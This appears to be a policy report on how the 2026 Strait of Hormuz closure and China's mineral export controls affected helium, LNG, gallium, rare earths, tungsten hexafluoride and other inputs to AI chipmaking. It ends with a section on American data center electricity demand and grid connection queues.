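Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June after the two sides extended a ceasefire, but its Revolutionary Guards declared the strait shut again within days, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). An attack damaged a Qatari tanker on 7 July, and Qatar's next LNG cargo did not leave until the end of the month, according to The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026). Ship trackers saw no Qatari LNG pass through in August, though some tankers may have crossed with their transponders off. Qatar's LNG exports were still severely disrupted in October, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026).

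Qatar has since recovered a good part of its trade, mostly with ships that hide their positions. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Qatari LNG Exports Set for Busiest Month Despited Increase in Insurance Costs* (2026) counts 21 tankers berthing at Ras Laffan in September, 35 in October and 36 in the first 25 days of November. Of the November tankers, 29 had switched off their tracking signals.

Estimates of the recovery vary. Analysts quoted in late November put exports at about 40 percent of the pre-war level. Two weeks earlier, gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) had put loadings at around half, and its *Qatari LNG Tanker Attack Threatens Recovery in Exports* (2026) put them at about two-thirds by early December. Loadings run ahead of exports because a full tanker may wait inside the Gulf, and ships without transponders are hard to count.

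The strait is now open to shipowners willing to pay for the risk. A projectile set another Qatari LNG tanker on fire there on 7 December. War insurance premiums have risen from about 0.25 percent of a ship's value to as much as 5 percent, or $12.5 million a voyage for a modern LNG tanker.

Helium leaves Qatar in special containers on ships other than tankers, so tanker counts are only a rough guide to helium exports. In early November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) still described about 30 percent of the world's helium supply as cut off.

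### What helium does in a fab

Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and some of it collects with natural gas. It makes up only about 0.04 percent of the gas in Qatar's main field, too little to extract for its own sake. But an LNG plant chills the gas to about −162°C, which turns most of it to liquid and leaves the helium as a gas, mixed with some nitrogen. So Qatar can produce helium cheaply while it is producing LNG, but can produce hardly any when it isn't.

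A fab uses helium mainly to control temperature. A machine etches a wafer in a vacuum chamber with a plasma, which heats the wafer from above. The wafer sits on a cooled plate, but the two surfaces touch at only a few points, and a vacuum carries almost no heat across the gaps. The machine fills the gaps with a thin layer of helium, which conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and doesn't react with silicon. Technicians also use helium to find leaks in vacuum chambers, because its atoms slip through tiny holes, and some machines use it to carry reactive vapors to the wafer.

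The alternatives to helium are poor. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better, but it is reactive and flammable. Neon is inert, but it conducts heat only a third as well, and the physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth says in DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) that most users who could switch already have, because helium has long been expensive compared with other gases.

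Nobody can stockpile much helium, either. Suppliers ship most of it as a liquid at about −269°C, and heat slowly leaks into even the best container and boils the helium away. A cargo has to reach its user within about 45 days of being liquefied. Chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply, according to Richard Brook, another consultant. Helium keeps indefinitely as a compressed gas, but storing it that way in bulk takes a cavern. Kornbluth counts only four privately owned ones in the world, three in Texas and one in Germany. The United States government kept a strategic reserve for decades and sold it in 2024.

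### Who depended on Qatar

Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, but East Asian chipmakers relied on Qatar for a much larger share of their supply. South Korea bought 64.7 percent of its imported helium from Qatar. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar.

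Four years earlier, Taiwan's figure had been 46 percent. The island's geography did not change in that time, so the extra exposure came from purchasing decisions that left Taiwan buying almost all its helium from Qatar, on the far side of the Strait of Hormuz.

American fabs were much safer. Intel and Micron get most of their helium from sources in the United States.

### The forecasts and the results

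In March and April, most published forecasts were pessimistic. Tom's Hardware predicted that the loss would affect fabs within weeks. DW warned that a long shortage could force companies to scale back their data center plans. In Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026), a materials researcher called helium a "fundamental physical constraint".

The most developed version of this argument is Piers Nash's *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (RealClearWire, 2026). Nash, who leads AI work at an insurance company, argued that the war had shown how fragile the supplies behind American AI were. The war had also damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf and delayed work on a Meta cable. Big chipmakers were still reporting no trouble in April, but Nash thought this showed "lag rather than immunity". He expected shortages to use up stocks first,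 then slow deliveries, and only then force fabs to choose which chips to make.

On 27 March, Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, predicted that chipmakers' supply managers would cope. His mid-May follow-up, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson 2026), found no measurable effect on chip sales or production ten weeks after the closure.

Ten weeks was too soon to refute Nash, because stocks could have covered most of that period and a wafer takes months to finish. TSMC's later results are better evidence. Its second-quarter revenue rose 12 percent from the previous quarter, to $40.2 billion, and its gross margin rose to 67.7 percent. *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives higher capacity use as one reason for the better margin. A fab that is short of helium has to run fewer wafers, so a shortage should have lowered capacity use. Management's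 prepared remarks did not mention helium.

TSMC's third-quarter revenue was about $0.9 billion above the top of its forecast. Its margin fell by 1.3 points, but in July TSMC had predicted a fall of about that size and attributed it to the cost of starting up its 2-nanometre process.

The evidence on memory is thinner. In March, SK Hynix said there was almost no chance that the shortage would affect it. Hutcheson notes that SK Hynix and Samsung had both reported limited helium stocks, but in May he saw no sign of trouble at either. On TSMC's July call, a Morgan Stanley analyst remarked that Samsung was making a huge profit from memory. Profits are weak evidence of steady output, because memory has become so scarce and expensive that a company could lose some production and still earn more. A plant closure would be easier to notice, and Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St.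 Louis, told Marketplace in November that she hadn't heard of any.

The forecasters were roughly right about the gas. Kornbluth had thought a restart within six weeks "highly unlikely", and the disruption has lasted more than nine months. But they wrongly assumed that a global shortage would leave fabs short too.

### How the fabs kept running

TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, so it has to buy only 10 to 20 litres for every 100 it uses. If it relied on Qatar as much as Taiwan as a whole did, the closure cut off 9 to 18 of the litres it had to buy. Recycling alone could not have made up the loss, because TSMC would have needed to recover about 98 or 99 percent of its helium. But recycling kept the shortfall small enough to buy elsewhere.

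Recycling also makes a stock last longer. Enough helium for six weeks of use lasts 30 weeks in a fab that recovers 80 percent, and 60 weeks in one that recovers 90 percent. That may explain why Arisa Liu, who directs a Taiwanese think tank, thought TSMC had enough for several months, while Brook spoke of six weeks. But if Brook meant six weeks of purchases, his figure already accounts for recycling and the stock would last only six weeks. ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026) reports that TSMC told investors in April it expected no near-term impact, citing its safety stock and its suppliers in several regions.

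Most of the new supply came from the United States, the largest helium producer. By mid-July it was the largest source of helium and similar gases for each of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. Before the war, the American chip industry's trade association had warned that helium pure enough for chipmaking came mainly from the Middle East and Russia. The speed of the switch suggests that gas companies could purify helium from other places without much delay. The French gas company Air Liquide opened a plant near the Taiwanese port of Taichung on 27 March.

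Chipmakers could also outbid almost every other helium buyer. A 3-nanometre wafer sells for roughly $20,000, so TSMC could pay several times the usual price for helium with little effect on its profits. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, by industry estimates, and the closure left about two-thirds of the supply, which was enough for every fab if other users went without. Kornbluth says suppliers already put semiconductors near the top of the list when they ration.

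Analysts expected fabs to similarly prioritize AI chips and cut production of cheaper ones. TSMC has shown no sign of having to do this.

Chipmakers had faced a similar shortage in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine stopped the country's two main neon plants, in Mariupol and Odesa. Ukraine had been purifying about half of the neon that chipmakers used in the lasers of older lithography machines. Neon prices rose several-fold, but chipmakers kept producing by recycling more, drawing on stocks and finding new suppliers. Neon was easier to replace than helium, which a country can start producing only if it has the right kind of gas field. Neon comes from the air, and large steelworks can collect it with the equipment that makes their oxygen. By October 2022, SK Hynix was getting about 40 percent of its neon from within South Korea.

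Nash reports that South Korea's industry ministry also warned that the country relies heavily on the Middle East for bromine. Memory makers use a bromine compound to etch silicon. However, much of the region's bromine comes from the Dead Sea, in Israel and Jordan, and can reach Asia without passing through Hormuz. Bromine also keeps far better than liquid helium. Nothing suggests that a shortage followed the warning.

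### Taiwan's other Qatari gas

The closure also threatened Taiwan's electricity supply. Before the war, Taiwan bought about a third of its LNG from Qatar and generated about half of its power from LNG, so roughly a sixth of its electricity depended on Qatari gas. Taiwan keeps only about ten days of gas in storage. In theory, losing this gas was a more urgent danger than losing helium, because fabs can recycle helium but not electricity.

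Taiwan had some time to react because tankers take about two weeks to sail from Qatar, and those already past the strait kept arriving. Its state energy company, CPC, then had to replace seven or eight million tonnes of LNG a year, about 2 percent of what the rest of the world still exported, which it could do by outbidding other buyers. In June, CPC hoped that Qatari shipments would return from early September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). The strait did not reopen in time, but TSMC still had its best quarter.

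Taiwan's small gas stock mattered much less than it would in a Chinese blockade, because the war cut off only one seller and a blockade would stop shipments from all of them. Taiwan's success in replacing Qatari gas is therefore weak evidence about how it would do in a blockade.

### Who paid

Securing supplies cost chipmakers a little more. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes less advanced chips, expected this to reduce its margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026, or about $8 million on quarterly revenue of about $1.6 billion. The same reduction would have cost TSMC $200 million in the second quarter, when its gross profit was about $27 billion.

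Smaller buyers fared worse. At Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, one of three helium suppliers has restricted deliveries. Spot prices roughly doubled, and research laboratories, which use liquid helium to cool magnets and instruments, cannot pass the cost on to customers. French Tech Journal's *How a hidden global helium crisis reveals the limits* reports that France's national research centre, the CNRS, paid €5 a litre in 2018 and €35 in 2023, well before this war. The CNRS spent around €2 million on helium in 2025, so a 20 percent increase would add about €400,000 a year.

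Gas buyers everywhere are still paying higher prices. In November, European gas prices were more than twice their pre-war level. Taiwan's purchases are a small part of the reason, since every cargo that CPC secured left a utility elsewhere without one.

Government export controls added to the shortage. China stopped helium exports on 10 July, with no fixed end date. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the Middle East's troubles to ease soon. China produces little helium but had been reselling Russia's, including to Europe, according to The Oregon Group's *China's helium ban strengthens US grip on global supply*. Russia has also imposed export controls on helium until the end of 2027, as The Deep Dive reports in *Russia Imposes Helium Export Controls Through 2027*. In October the US Energy Department added helium to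 its list of critical materials.

### Did substitution win, or did the dependence move?

A possibilist can read all this as clear support for their view. The strait closed and the plant behind it stopped, but chipmakers found a way around both within months, much less than the five years that counted as quick in the comparison of theories. Neither the United States nor China lost the ability to build frontier models.

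A partial failure probably would not have changed that either. If the closure had cut a developer's new compute by 10 percent while the largest sites kept doubling every seven months, the developer would have fallen about one month behind. The conclusion about models is still provisional because chips made in the summer are only now going into data centers.

Determinists can reply that chipmakers replaced Qatari supplies but still need helium, which comes from a few fields. They now get more of it from the United States, which has 8.49 billion cubic metres of recoverable helium, second only to Qatar's 10.1 billion, according to US Geological Survey estimates. At the 2025 production rate of about 81 million cubic metres a year, the US supply would last about a century. Wang (2026) identifies the danger in the headline *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*.

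The reply is right about helium itself. Fabs would have had a much harder time if the closure had cut off North America, which produced 46 percent of the world's helium in 2025. Qatar, Algeria and Russia together could not have quickly made up the loss, and American chipmakers would have lost their main source. The 2026 closure was an easier test because it cut off only the industry's second-largest supplier.

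But the same history shows that the location of deposits has had little influence on where buyers get their helium, which has depended on investment, price and war. The United States and Canada supplied three-quarters of the world's helium as recently as 2010. Their share fell because Qatar built plants to separate helium from gas it was already selling, and in 2026 Asian buyers moved back to North American suppliers within a few months.

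Dependence on American helium also gives Washington less new power over Taiwan and South Korea than it might seem to, because both already rely on the United States for their largest AI customers, parts of their chipmaking equipment and military protection. A US government that wanted to pressure them would have stronger tools than helium, which American companies want to sell.

Helium's location may matter more to China than to any other state. China imports most of the helium it uses, from Qatar and Russia among others, and is unlikely to trust the United States as a replacement supplier. Russia's biggest helium plant is in the Amur region, which borders China, so its helium can reach Chinese fabs overland, where no navy can intercept it. This overland route is the part of the story that best fits Mackinder's theory. The plant was meant to supply up to a quarter of world demand, but explosions,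 technical failures and Western sanctions have kept it well below capacity.

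## China's mineral controls: gallium, germanium, tungsten and rare earths

China has to import helium, but most of the world buys refined gallium, germanium, tungsten and rare earths from China. Since 2023 the Chinese government has restricted exports of all of them, largely in response to American chip controls and tariffs. China's advantage is the plants that turn ore into pure metal. Most of the ores are common and other countries mine plenty of them, so Feffer (2026) is only partly right to write in *The Dawn of a New Cold War* that "China has the rocks, and America has the chips".

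### Where the minerals go

Latitude Media counts at least 20 minerals in a single GPU, most of them in tiny amounts. Of gallium, germanium, tungsten and rare earths, only tungsten and germanium play much of a role in the processor itself. Tungsten fills the microscopic holes that connect transistors to the wiring above them. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites an estimate of 10 grams of tungsten in an ordinary rack server. Chipmakers also grow a silicon-germanium alloy in some transistors to help current flow. Even a 50-nanometre layer of pure germanium across a whole wafer would weigh less than 20 milligrams.

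Gallium mostly goes into the equipment around the accelerator. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in some of the lasers that send data between racks and in power chips that convert electricity with less waste. Germanium is also used in optical fiber, where it helps keep light inside the glass.

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used mainly in strong permanent magnets. These magnets drive the motors that position wafers in lithography machines, and they are also used in vacuum pumps, cooling fans and hard disks. Toolmakers line etching chambers with a compound of yttrium, a rare earth, because it withstands plasma.

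The amounts are small compared with AI spending. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* cites International Energy Agency (IEA) projections that data center growth in 2030 will require the equivalent of 11 percent of the world's 2024 demand for gallium, 3 percent for rare earths, and 2 percent for copper and silicon.

The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year, so 11 percent is at most 110 tonnes, which would cost about $200 million at the record price of April 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that five American companies plan almost $700 billion of capital spending this year, so a higher gallium price will not keep any of them out of AI. The controls can hurt them only if the metal is unavailable, or if a supplier several steps back in the supply chain cannot get it.

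### Common ore, few refineries

Gallium occurs as an impurity in bauxite, the ore of aluminum, at about 50 grams per tonne. A refinery dissolves crushed bauxite in hot caustic soda, lets an aluminum compound crystallize out, and reuses the liquid on more ore. Gallium stays in the liquid and builds up with each cycle until the refinery can extract it with additional equipment. The roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite mined each year contain more than 20 times as much gallium as the world uses.

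Few refineries outside China have the extra unit needed to recover gallium, because gallium earns little compared with aluminum. Hart and Funaiole (2026), in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, attribute China's 99 percent share of newly produced gallium largely to industrial policies that pushed competitors out of the market. China imports more than half of its bauxite, mostly from Guinea, which has no gallium industry. Germanium is also a by-product, mainly of zinc and coal. Companies don't open zinc mines for the germanium, so production responds slowly when its price rises.

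Rare earths are hard to separate from each other. Neighboring elements such as praseodymium and neodymium behave almost identically, so refiners mix the dissolved metals with an oily solvent that takes up one slightly more readily than the other, and repeat. If each round multiplies the ratio of the two by β, then getting both to 99.9 percent purity takes at least

*N* = 2 ln(999) / ln(β)

rounds. For this pair β is about 1.5, which makes *N* 34. Working plants need more rounds than the minimum, and then they have other pairs to separate. The process leaves a lot of acidic waste, and some ores also leave radioactive thorium.

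In the 1980s a mine at Mountain Pass, California, supplied most of the world's rare earths. It closed in 2002, after wastewater spills and years of cheap Chinese competition. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American dependence, attributes China's rise to subsidies, lax environmental enforcement and very large plants. It cites an estimate that China invested about $57 billion in critical minerals between 2000 and 2021, compared with about $2 billion by the United States and Europe combined.

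China now accounts for about 60 percent of rare earth mining, more than 90 percent of refining and close to 90 percent of finished magnets. It imports much of its heavy rare earth ore from Myanmar. Rhodium Group's *China Critical Mineral Chokepoints* (2026) describes a similar pattern for gallium, with China dominant in refining and in intermediate products such as wafers, while mining and final use are more spread out.

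Tungsten fits this pattern less well, since China also mines more than 80 percent of the world's supply. Geology partly explains that share, but other countries still produce about 14,000 tonnes a year.

### From licences to a truce

China had used mineral exports to put pressure on another country before. In September 2010, after Japan's coast guard detained a Chinese trawler captain near disputed islands, Chinese customs stopped rare earth shipments to Japan. Rare earth prices rose roughly tenfold over the following year. The recent controls began as paperwork requirements and later expanded.

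| Date | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use sales to the American military | In force |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other metals | In force |
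| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and for some goods made abroad | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Early 2026 | Halt to exports of certain controlled materials to Japan | Japan still short in July |

China's December 2024 ban came a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. Its October 2025 rules went furthest. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the buyer made chips at 14 nanometres or below, or worked on AI with possible military uses. Washington had similarly applied its own rules to foreign products to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. Both controls are examples of what Farrell and Newman call weaponized interdependence.

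The foreign provisions were due to start on 1 December 2025. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and in November China suspended the October rules and the ban on sales to the United States for a year.

China has now extended both suspensions by two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) covers the rare earth controls, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) covers the dual-use export controls. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes a pause "through 2027", but the pause ends on 27 January.

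Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that China's general licensing requirements remain while its ban on exporting critical minerals is suspended (Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Chinese officials can therefore still refuse a sale.

### Gallium and magnets after the truce

Gallium is an example of how much the licences matter. China's exports of the raw metal fell 94 percent in 2025, and Hart and Funaiole found no recovery by May 2026, six months after the ban was supposed to stop applying. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers, said it had generally received permits for Asia and Europe but none for the United States. Gallium's price outside China reached $1,850 a kilogram in April, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady.

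Hart and Funaiole offer four explanations: a backlog of applications, real concern about military uses, an attempt to favor Chinese makers of gallium chips, and a wish to keep bargaining power. They find the backlog explanation less convincing as time passes. The other three would lead officials to act the same way, so we cannot distinguish them using the trade figures.

US imports of raw gallium still rose significantly in 2025, mainly from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which recover it from chipmaking scrap. Some Chinese suppliers also mislabeled shipments and sent them through third countries. Recycling is limited, however, because the scrap ultimately comes from Chinese metal.

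The April 2025 rare earth licensing requirements did more visible damage. Carmakers reported disruptions within weeks, and aerospace companies rationed supplies. Seth (2026), in *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths*, reports factory shutdowns across the developed world, including in the United States. Exports resumed after the October truce, though not fully to Japan.

AI chip production shows no comparable damage. TSMC's revenue kept rising through the third quarter of 2026. American AI companies were short of chips in May, according to CNAS, but their demand had grown far faster than fabs could add capacity. Any output lost to a mineral shortage was too small to show in TSMC's results.

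### Tungsten hexafluoride

The closest the mineral controls have come to AI chips is a gas called tungsten hexafluoride, or WF₆. A fab passes it over a hot wafer together with hydrogen:

WF₆ + 3H₂ → W + 6HF

The tungsten (W) settles into the holes in the chip, and pumps remove the hydrogen fluoride. Logic chips and high-bandwidth memory need tungsten, but flash storage needs the most, because a wafer of 200-layer flash goes through about 200 rounds of deposition (Zhao, 2026, *日本两厂7月停产在即，芯片制造关键气体六氟化钨价格暴涨200%*). Chipmakers have begun to use molybdenum instead, but 石 (2026, *日本停产六氟化钨反转？*) expects it to replace less than 0.4 percent of WF₆ demand by 2027.

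Two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, make about a quarter of the world's tungsten hexafluoride, and they get nearly all their tungsten from China. From February to April 2026, China exported no high-purity tungsten powder to Japan. A Korean trade publication then reported that the Japanese suppliers were preparing to cut production and had warned customers of possible interruptions. English-language outlets reported this as a permanent halt from July, a claim Zhao repeats. But on 8 June Kanto Denka told investors that it could still buy tungsten and, with recycled material and supplies from other countries, did not expect to stop production. In July, *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026) found that the gas was still available.

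In June the South China Morning Post reported that tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆) cost more than 1,700 yuan ($251) a kilogram, triple the price a year earlier. The controls were only part of the cause. TECHCET's *Supply Tightening Expected for Specialty Electronic Gases* (2022) had forecast tight supplies of WF₆ by 2025 or 2026 from rising demand alone. Liang (2026), in *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock*, also cites demand for AI chips and flash memory, as well as low stocks.

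World output is 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. If chipmakers bought all of it at $251 a kilogram, they would pay about $2.1 billion, or roughly 0.2 percent of the chip industry's $1 trillion in sales.

Tungsten makes up about 62 percent of tungsten hexafluoride by weight, so a year's output of the gas contains roughly 5,200 tonnes of the metal. Mines outside China produce more than twice that amount. Most of their tungsten goes into cutting tools and hard alloys, and chipmakers could outbid those buyers, much as they did for helium. They would still need someone to purify the tungsten, and 石 argues that only China can reliably supply chip-grade powder in large quantities.

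Building and qualifying a new gas source takes 18 to 24 months. To qualify the gas, a fab runs test wafers with it, checks that the share of good chips does not fall, and sometimes gets the chip's buyer to agree. Fabs have good reason to be slow, because their hundreds of steps depend on one another and an impurity can ruin months of work.

The quickest alternative to Japanese gas made from Chinese powder may be Chinese gas. China's largest producer, Peric, already supplies TSMC and Micron, according to 石, who puts Chinese prices at 60 to 70 percent of Japanese ones. Peric can make 2,000 tonnes a year and plans to add another 1,000 in 2027. Liu (2026) reports in *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* that memory makers in South Korea, the United States and China are driving up demand. China can take customers from Japan by restricting powder while selling gas, and a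 fab that switches to escape the shortage becomes more dependent on China.

### The other gases

WF₆ is one of about 60 chemicals that a fab cannot do without. *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute paper by Chris Miller and Carl Jackson, estimates that specialty gases and chemicals are a $5 billion industry supplying a $1 trillion chip industry. Chip companies long gave the smaller industry little attention because of its size, but the failure of even a small supplier could cause them large losses.

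In *The Chemistry of Chips*, a ChinaTalk interview, Jackson says China controls about 70 percent of the world's fluorspar, the source of the fluorine gases that fabs use for etching and cleaning. After 2014, Chinese provinces competed to build gas plants with money from the national chip fund. One Chinese producer can now make 55,000 tonnes a year of nitrogen trifluoride, a cleaning gas, while the whole country needs about 8,000.

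Jackson says that Taiwan is "100% reliant" on Chinese supply chains and that its fabs would shut down if China restricted nitrogen trifluoride. This looks too strong. Earlier in the same interview, he says that a typical fab buys from every region, probably except China. Both statements can be true only if he means that foreign suppliers themselves depend on Chinese ingredients. South Korea and Japan both make nitrogen trifluoride. Jackson says that when an explosion shut a Japanese plant in 2024, the effect on chipmakers was small because the gas was abundant and ordinary cylinders could carry it.

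His point about storage is harder to dismiss. Fabs keep barely any safety stock of many gases, and their permits often limit them to about a month's supply of the dangerous ones. Losing several gases at once, along with the fluorspar used to make them, would be much worse than anything fabs have faced so far. Miller and Jackson think complete American self-sufficiency is unrealistic. They recommend mineral reserves, more varied suppliers, selected new plants, and backup suppliers that fabs qualify in advance.

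### How long can a frontier lab wait?

Replacing Chinese supplies would take anywhere from months to a decade, depending on the material. Existing plants elsewhere can supply nitrogen trifluoride within months, while a new WF₆ supplier needs 18 to 24 months. New gallium plants will not reach full capacity before mid-2027 at best, four years after China first required export licences. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* forecasts that most rare earth projects outside China will reach scale only around 2035.

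A developer that received no new chips would not have that long. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. If American progress stopped and Chinese progress continued at the same pace, China would catch up in seven months, and the United States would be more than twelve months behind after 19. That is within the time it takes to qualify a new gas supplier.

But these assumptions are extreme. As in a blockade of Taiwan, American developers would keep the largest stock of chips. They could also improve their methods, while Chinese developers would lose stronger American models to learn from. A partial shortage is more realistic. If both Japanese WF₆ producers had stopped and the loss had cut compute at the largest AI sites by a quarter, those sites would have fallen about three months behind, assuming compute doubles every seven months. The delay would have been shorter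 if fabs had put AI chips first.

The ten-year wait for rare earths matters less to AI than to carmakers. A lithography machine already running needs new magnets only as spare parts. The chip industry needs only a small share of the world's magnets, so the first plants outside China could supply it long before they could meet world demand.

### Reserves, price floors and Pax Silica

Metals, unlike liquid helium, can be stored for long periods. The American government is spending $12 billion on Project Vault, a reserve of strategic minerals. In theory, that would buy more than six years of the world's gallium, even at the record price. But no seller has that much gallium, and Hart and Funaiole warn that large government purchases during a shortage raise prices and make the shortage worse.

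Chinese producers can also cut prices until a new competitor fails. The Pentagon took a stake of about 15 percent in MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for ten years for the mixture of neodymium and praseodymium used in magnets. The government pays the difference whenever the market price is lower. At $60 a kilogram, roughly the price when the two sides made the deal, the subsidy on 6,000 tonnes a year would be $300 million, which is expensive for a mineral program but tiny compared with the cost of an AI data center.

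Allied governments are investing too. A planned gallium plant beside an alumina refinery in Western Australia would make about 100 tonnes a year, close to the amount the IEA expects data center growth to require in 2030.

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, tries to coordinate such projects and secure the supply chain from minerals to AI. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom, and it held a summit in Washington in June. Jacob Helberg, the official behind it, told Seth that China's controls had put American allies "on alert". Pax Silica is too new to judge by its results.

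Early progress in diversifying supply is uneven. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) finds that rare earth refining became slightly less concentrated between 2023 and 2025 because of the United States and Malaysia, while refining of energy minerals as a whole became more concentrated. According to the IEA, announced projects would give countries outside China nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earth mining capacity by 2035, but less than 40,000 tonnes of refining capacity and about 18,000 tonnes of capacity for metals, alloys and magnets. Without more factories, some of the ore would still have to go to China. Japan, which began diversifying after 2010, has cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

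### What Beijing got in return

China's mineral controls won it concessions from the United States. Around the Busan meeting, Washington lowered its tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* also credits the controls with halting new U.S. technology restrictions. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House included in its list of results that China "will address U.S. concerns" about shortages of rare earths and other minerals. The White House named yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, but not gallium, germanium or tungsten.

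That halt did not last. The American rule against remote access took effect in the same week that Trump and Xi met again, and more blacklistings followed on 23 November. The next day China extended its suspension of the mineral ban anyway. China may be saving the threat for the talks before the trade truce expires on 10 January, or it may have decided that carrying it out would do China too much harm.

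Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke* that American chip controls will stay effective longer than China's rare earth controls. Published forecasts don't clearly support him, since analysts expect Chinese EUV machines some time after 2030 and large-scale rare earth supplies outside China only around 2035. His case is stronger for AI alone, because the West needs a few tonnes of the right materials, while China needs EUV machines, which only ASML has managed to build.

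No state has yet lost its place at the AI frontier because of the mineral controls. Japan has faced the harshest cutoff, but it had no frontier developer. The United States has paid more for gallium but has kept its lead in AI.

The controls may have helped China more by preserving its access to American chips. If fear of another mineral cutoff delayed the remote access rule by a year, Chinese companies had an extra year to rent foreign computing capacity, which makes up about a third of their compute. If their compute grows fivefold a year, losing that third would set them back about three months. No public evidence shows that minerals caused the delay, but Rhodium Group thinks worry about Chinese retaliation has shaped White House chip policy.

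## The United States: electricity, water and local consent

American data centers run mostly on domestic supplies, although American chipmakers may need Chinese gallium. The United States produces more natural gas than any other country and has large rivers and plenty of open land. These resources could explain much of the American lead if energy and water decide where companies build frontier AI, but American developers are still short of power, and some are short of water.

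### How much power AI needs

The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that American data centers of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. The report multiplies the number of servers and chips in use by the power each one draws, then adds cooling and other overhead. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

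The International Energy Agency expects much slower growth. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, it forecasts that total American electricity use will rise by a little over 420 TWh in five years, and in *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, it attributes about half of that rise, roughly 210 TWh, to data centers. Smith and colleagues expect data centers to add 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030. The extra year in their forecast explains only a little of the difference.

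Smith and colleagues attribute their disagreement with an earlier IEA forecast to different assumptions about chip shipments. They base their own forecast on the chips that companies are expected to buy and don't consider whether the grid can power them. The IEA does consider this, and concludes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that bottlenecks make faster growth less likely before 2030. If Smith and colleagues are right about the chips and the IEA is right about the grid, there won't be enough power for some of the chips.

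Forecasts in gigawatts look higher still. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects American data center demand to reach about 118 gigawatts by 2030 and 207 by 2033. Smith and colleagues' forecast of 649 TWh a year equals an average draw of only 74 gigawatts, but it implies 148 gigawatts of grid connections because data centers use about half of the grid capacity they ask for.

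Training frontier models takes only a small share of American electricity. A one-gigawatt campus running all year uses 8.76 TWh, or 0.2 percent of the roughly 4,390 TWh that the federal Energy Information Administration expects American power plants to generate this year (EconoTimes, 2026). Even the 9-gigawatt system that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030 would use less than 2 percent. The country has enough electricity for this, but it is hard to get a gigawatt or more to one place soon.

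### Plenty of gas, long queues

A new power plant has to wait for the grid operator to study whether existing lines can carry its output. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that connecting a new source of power took an average of five years in 2023, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. In 2024, the median project waited 30 months for approval and another 35 to start operating. Operators designed the process for a few large plants and now receive requests from thousands of small solar and wind farms. Data center developers also lengthen the queues because many request power at several sites and build at only one. Industry insiders say that developers withdraw two-thirds of data center requests when they have to pay to keep their place.

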